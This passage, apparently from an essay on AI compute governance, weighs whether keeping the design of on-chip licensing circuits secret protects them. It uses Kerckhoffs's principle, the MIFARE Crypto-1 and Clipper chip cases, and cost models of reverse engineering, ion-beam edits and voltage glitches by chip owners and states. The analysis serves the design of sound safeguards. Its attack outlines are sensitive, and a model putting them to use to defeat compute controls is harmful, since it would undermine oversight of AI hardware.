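*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys protections from design to manufacturing, concludes that no single technique is sufficient, and recommends combining several. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites this work and notes that an update can't repair altered doping or a substituted die once the chips are in use. It proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, using equipment that doesn't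 require both sides to trust any single processor. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise proposes a system for existing AI hardware that doesn't require deep inspection of silicon. Inspectors would still have to control site access and check that the devices are wired and installed correctly.

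## What secrecy of the design is still worth

Inspectors need the design of a licensing circuit to check that the foundry built it. If the inspectors work for a rival state that owns the same chips, the manufacturer can't share the design with them and still keep it secret from the chips' owner. It then loses whatever protection came from secrecy.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Discussions of design secrecy usually start with Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second is that the system, meaning the codebooks, tables and machines, must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key must stay secret, and the third requirement is that users can change it whenever they like.

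His reasons were practical. An army's cipher has many users, and any battle one of them fights in could expose the system. He would have abandoned the French army's codebook for that reason alone. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also expected officers who had studied codebreaking to make fewer of the mistakes that give away a key.

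A maker of AI chips is in a worse position than the army Kerckhoffs wrote about, because it sells the machine to the people it wants to restrict. It also can't change the wiring of a chip it has already sold, though it can replace a key in rewritable memory. Kerckhoffs's second requirement is only that the protection hold if the design gets out, so the manufacturer can still keep the design secret.

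### What still works when the owner knows everything

Suppose an owner has the complete and correct design of a licensing or attestation circuit, including the layout and the designers' notes.

| Protection | Does it survive? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Signed licences | Yes | The regulator's private key, which is not on the chip |
| Device identity and licence number | Yes | Memory that the owner can't rewrite |
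| Attestation with a private key unique to each chip | Yes | Keeping each key unreadable |
| Licence codes made with one key shared by all chips | Only until somebody reads the key from one chip | Keeping every copy of the key unreadable |
| Decoys and camouflaged gates | No | The owner not knowing which gates are real |
| An undocumented test mode that skips the check | No | The owner not knowing the mode exists |

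The defences that O'Gara and colleagues list against forged and reused licences are all in the first two rows, so none of them depends on keeping the circuit secret.

Kerckhoffs's rule applies less well to the wire that enables the arithmetic units. Kerckhoffs assumed an enemy who captures a machine to read someone else's messages, but the owner of a licensed chip wants to change what their own machine does. No key protects the wire itself, so an owner who knows where it is can try to cut or reconnect it with a focused ion beam, which can remove and deposit metal on a finished chip. The wire's position is therefore useful to such an owner, and a design that is safe to publish needs some other way to protect the wire.

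One option is to have many such wires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes another of Petrie's designs, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. A block has about 9,000 gates, or 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. If disabling one block with an ion beam took ten minutes, disabling all 10,000 would take 69 days per chip, even if the attacker had a complete map.

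A mature-node chip has less room for these blocks. By the rough density used earlier, a 100 mm² die at 28 nm that is half memory has about 50 million logic cells. If the blocks took up 1% of those cells, there would be about 55 of them, and an ion beam could disable them in nine hours. Ansari also considers 40,000 transistors barely enough for a block with protection against power measurements and voltage glitches, so the real number of blocks could be lower.

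### A secret cipher in more than a billion cards

MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip from NXP, formerly part of Philips, used in transport tickets and door passes, including London's Oyster card. It encrypts its communication with a cipher called Crypto-1. NXP kept the cipher secret for 14 years while more than a billion units shipped. The cipher appeared only in hardware, so there was no program to disassemble.

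*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* describes how Nohl, Evans and colleagues recovered it with simple equipment. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, which took half an hour, and polished away the chip's layers with very fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion. The chip measured about one square millimetre and kept tilting, so each photograph showed parts of several layers. They took several sets of photographs with an ordinary light microscope and used free panorama software to assemble a complete image of each of the six layers.

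The chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types of gate. The researchers worked out each type by hand, and template matching found the other copies in under ten minutes. They then looked for the cipher, which had to contain a register of at least 48 bits and a number of XOR gates. They found both in one corner, beside a circuit that looked like a random number generator because it had an output but no input. They traced the wires in only these two areas. The tracing took considerable manual work and produced errors, which they caught by repeating it and checking for statistical properties that a cipher should have.

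The researchers could not tell from the gates in what order the key and the card's identity number entered the register. They experimented with a programmable card reader instead of recovering the control logic. They changed bits of the key and the identity number together and noted which combinations the card still accepted. The pattern revealed the order, which completed their reconstruction of the cipher.

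Crypto-1 turned out to be weak. An array of 64 programmable chips could try every 48-bit key in under 50 minutes. The card's random numbers had only 16 bits, and the generator restarted from the same state at each power-up, so an attacker who controlled the timing could get the same number every time. With tables computed in advance, finding a key took seconds. In a later talk, Nohl (2008) listed an algebraic attack that needed 30 seconds on an ordinary computer and would have worked even with good random numbers.

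The researchers announced their results in December 2007. *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008) reports that by the following month, the Dutch government was reconsidering its plan to use the cards for a national ticketing system. A group at Radboud University was also reverse engineering the cipher, using a device that imitated a card. Its statement, *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, says the chip researchers' presentation helped.

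Fourteen years is much longer than an AI chip stays in use, so this could be called a success for secrecy, but it's hard to know how much of that time to credit to secrecy and how much to lack of interest. Few people gain much from breaking the cipher on a bus ticket, and the first published attempt to recover it from silicon needed no special laboratory. An AI developer with thousands of restricted chips would have a reason to start at once, though the 28 nm features would slow it down because a light microscope can't separate the lower wires.

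NXP also had a financial reason to use a weak secret cipher, but it doesn't apply to AI chips. The cards cost about half a euro each, while cards with established ciphers cost at least twice as much. The cryptography on MIFARE Classic took up about 400 gates, compared with 3,400 for the smallest known AES circuit at the time. On a die with 50 million logic cells, 3,400 gates are less than 0.01% of the logic, so an AI chip has ample room for a published cipher.

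### The Clipper chip

In 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. O'Gara and colleagues recount that the National Security Agency had developed it with a backdoor that let government agencies listen to calls once they established their authority to do so. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts and planned to deposit with two different agencies.

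The government classified the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and had it built into tamper-resistant silicon. The privacy of a call depended on the key, consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. The secrecy was meant to stop other companies from making compatible phones with the same strong cipher but no backdoor. A licensing circuit similarly makes a valuable function available only together with a control that the user would rather not have.

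At the start of a call, the chip sent an access field containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only the authorities could recover it. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the field passed a 16-bit checksum test. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could feed random fields to a chip until one passed. This took an average of 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, tries, which was possible in less than an hour. The other chip would then accept the false field and communicate with full encryption, but a wiretapper couldn't recover the key from the field.

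Blaze didn't need to open a chip or know how Skipjack worked to find the flaw, which was in the protocol around the cipher. The cipher stayed secret until the government declassified it in 1998, but the scheme had failed by then. O'Gara and colleagues attribute the chip's poor adoption to a combination of concerns, including privacy and technical weaknesses that could lead to leaks. Secrecy made those concerns harder to answer. The government let a few outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, but everyone else had to trust their assessment.

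The same attack would not work on a properly signed licence, because guessing a valid signature would take vastly more than 65,536 tries. It could work on a shortcut, such as a short code that a designer added to save chip area and expected nobody to notice.

### Paying once and paying for every chip

Learning a design is a one-time cost, while altering chips or extracting their keys is a cost for each one. The average cost per chip is:

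cost per chip = (cost of the study ÷ number of chips) + physical work on each chip

Suppose the study costs $5 million and the owner has 100,000 chips. The study then costs $50 a chip. If each chip also needs $1,000 of physical work, that work costs $100 million in total, 20 times as much as the study.

If all the chips share a secret key, the owner has to do the $1,000 of work on only one of them. After reading the key from that chip, the owner can write licences for the rest. Both attacks in the table begin with the $5 million study.

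| Number of chips | Cost per chip if each needs physical work | Cost per chip if one shared secret unlocks all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $51,000 | $50,010 |
| 10,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| 100,000 | $1,050 | $50 |

For an owner with 100 chips, the study accounts for almost all of the cost, so a secret design is a real obstacle. For an owner with 100,000 chips, doubling the cost of the study adds only $50 per chip. A manufacturer could add the same amount by making the physical work on each chip 5% more expensive. The $5 million figure may also be too high, since the earlier estimate of staff costs for a block that the owner first has to find is $2 to $17 per chip.

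The two costs aren't fully independent, because knowing the layout can make the work on each chip much cheaper, as in the laser attack described earlier. Secrecy is therefore worth more when the design has a weakness that makes every chip easy to attack. But a manufacturer that knew of such a weakness would do better to fix it.

### The case for keeping the design private

Secrecy has little downside if the circuit is also safe without it, and it can delay an attacker. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator lasts about three years and that product generations are two years apart. Finding and understanding a licensing block was estimated earlier to take 11 to 86 weeks. An owner who started on the day of purchase, and could bypass the check as soon as the analysis ended, would have 70 to 145 weeks of unrestricted use left in a three-year life. If the analysis took the full 86 weeks,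 secrecy would protect the rule for more than half of the chip's life.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries similarly argued that military orders needed to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. Licensing circuits have the same problem, since understanding one chip means understanding every copy. For a revised chip on the same process, the estimate falls to 3 to 10 weeks.

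To restore the delay, a manufacturer has to change the design substantially. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making several different designs and building key parts from reconfigurable logic, so that a successful attack affects only some of the chips. If the 100,000 chips came in ten designs and each design needed its own $5 million study, the study cost would rise from $50 to $500 per chip. But later studies would probably cost less than the first, and the manufacturer would have to design and test ten versions.

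Secrecy also reduces the number of capable attackers. Karadağ and colleagues describe a field with few skilled people and very expensive equipment, so an owner who needs a netlist has few places to get one. If the design were public, a university group or a small firm could look for flaws without a microscope. This benefit ends once someone publishes the recovered design. After Crypto-1 became public, others could attack the cards without repeating the work on the silicon.

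Uncertainty may deter some owners even after they've analyzed the chip. An owner who has found one usage meter can't be sure there isn't another, or that a bypassed chip won't report the change the next time it signs a statement. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and are very afraid of discovery, attackers who spend a lot but still want to avoid it, and attackers who don't care who finds out. Uncertainty should deter the first two most. An attacker who doesn't care about discovery can test a bypass on a few chips, watch what happens and try again.

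### How evaluators and experts rate it

Security evaluators give secrecy some credit. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, uses points to rate how difficult an attack is. An attack gets more points if it requires restricted knowledge of the product, or more time, expertise, access or equipment. An owner who can photograph the chip doesn't need the manufacturer's documents, but has to spend more time and use better equipment. Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder to the extent that reverse engineering the chip is harder than reading those documents.

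The interviews by Hepp and colleagues give a rough idea of how experts weigh the secrecy of a design. In the resulting scoring system, the information available about a design has a weight of 0.35. Weights of 0.69 to 0.75 apply to the other four attributes that determine how easy an attack is: the attacker's position in the supply chain, the reverse engineering result needed, the difficulty of the attack that follows and the access needed to the supply chain.

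The system assigns three values to open, partly open and closed designs, running from 0.41 to 0.87. The published examples indicate that closed designs get the highest value, although one might expect open designs to. The laser attack on a closed chip scores 6.6 out of 10 for exploitability, which requires a value of 0.87. With 0.41, it would score 6.1. The system thus appears to rate an attack as more serious if it needs no published information, so these values don't measure how much protection secrecy provides.

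Switching between an open and a closed design changes the exploitability score by about 8% in either direction. Raising the difficulty of the follow-up attack from a hobbyist's level to one that needs a state's resources lowers the score by about 24%. So the experts considered secrecy relevant but less important than the other attributes. The weight may understate secrecy's value, however, because somebody with the published design could skip much of the reverse engineering, which the system scores separately. The weight is also based on about 19 usable interviews, in which the experts rated attacks in general, not attacks on licensing circuits.

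### What secrecy costs the designer

The main drawback of keeping a design secret is that fewer people look for mistakes. Outside reviewers would have needed no new mathematics to see that a 16-bit random number generator that restarts at every power-up is unsafe, and they could have pointed this out before NXP had shipped a billion cards. Nohl concluded from the case that obscurity adds security only in the short run and that the lack of peer review does damage later. The Radboud statement recommends letting experts scrutinise the design and keeping only the keys secret.

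Early review is especially valuable for a circuit in silicon, because an update can't rewire it. Reusable designs for the most sensitive parts already exist. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend basing their guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a chip's security core. But publishing a design doesn't guarantee a good review. Somebody has to pay experts to spend months on it, and an attacker may find a flaw first and keep quiet. A manufacturer could also hire reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, which would catch many mistakes without making the design public.

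Private review is less convincing to a rival state. A secret circuit that can switch off a country's AI chips looks much like a backdoor, and that country's government has no reason to trust reviewers chosen by the other side. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with using features built into AI chips to verify international agreements. They call for thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware designs for authenticating firmware, protecting data during processing and preventing tampering.

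Whether the design can stay secret therefore depends on the rule being enforced. A state that enforces its own export controls can keep the circuit secret, because the chips' foreign owner doesn't have to trust the circuit. In a treaty between two states, each would want to inspect the circuit in its own chips and in the other's. They might agree to keep the design from third parties, but each would still be revealing it to the other, the chip owner it most wants to restrict.

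### Do attacks by states scale?

Ansari sorts the possible attackers into three tiers and sets a different standard of protection for the top one:

| Tier | Attacks to expect | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms | Changed firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-resourced groups outside government | Power measurements, voltage glitches and some physical attacks | Cheating costs more than complying |
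| States | Editing circuits with ion beams, probing wires, full reverse engineering | The attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

The tiers are useful because no chip has to withstand every attacker. But they seem to separate firms from states too sharply for reverse engineering at mature nodes. A firm can hire a commercial laboratory to analyse a 28 nm block, so full reverse engineering is not limited to states.

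Ansari argues that the attacks in the top tier don't scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a highly capable attacker. Whether that is right depends on how many chips there are and how much each is worth. Suppose an ion-beam machine can alter one chip a day. A state with 100 machines would need 50 days for 5,000 chips and 2.7 years for 100,000, which is nearly the whole life of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that typical frontier training runs use more than 100,000 advanced chips. So the claim seems reasonable for a frontier cluster, but too strong for a few thousand chips.

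Whether it is worth getting around a chip's restriction also depends on the chip's price. Spending $1,000 on the work adds 5% to the cost of a $20,000 AI processor, and a state that couldn't buy unrestricted processors would probably pay it. The same work would triple the cost of a $500 chip made on an old process. The owner might do better to buy more chips, unless all of them had the same restriction.

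There is also some evidence that physical work on many devices can be organised cheaply. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. These lines modified circuit boards, which is much easier than cutting a wire inside a die, so the reports are only weak evidence that ion-beam edits could be made cheaply on many chips. They are better evidence for voltage glitches, which an attacker might cause by adding a small circuit to each board. A state could use one expensive study to find the right moment for the glitch, then have a factory add the circuit to every board.

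Reverse engineering is also in the top tier, but a state that has recovered the design can use that knowledge on every chip without repeating the work. If it finds a shared key or a flaw in how the chip reads licences, it may be able to attack each further chip just by sending it a file. State attacks fail to scale only if each chip still needs slow physical work after the attacker has understood the design.

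Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states, because a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging can reach an entire production run. A state that recovered the whole design could also manufacture its own version without the licence check, since several countries have factories that can make 28 nm chips. It would need a nearly perfect netlist of the entire die, estimated earlier at seven months to five years of work, and would have to adapt the design to its own factory. This second attack is the strongest reason to keep the rest of an AI chip's design secret, even if the manufacturer publishes the licensing circuit.

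The standard for states, that an attack should leave evidence, works better for altered chips than for stolen knowledge. Inspectors can open a sample of the chips in a data centre and look for cut wires, but the owner can reverse engineer chips in a laboratory and report them as failed. Even 100 chips used up this way would be only 0.1% of a stock of 100,000, and inspectors would struggle to distinguish them from ordinary breakdowns. Inspectors could ask for the remains of every failed chip, but the owner might return a different, genuinely damaged die and keep the one it had studied, unless each die carried an identity that inspectors could still read.
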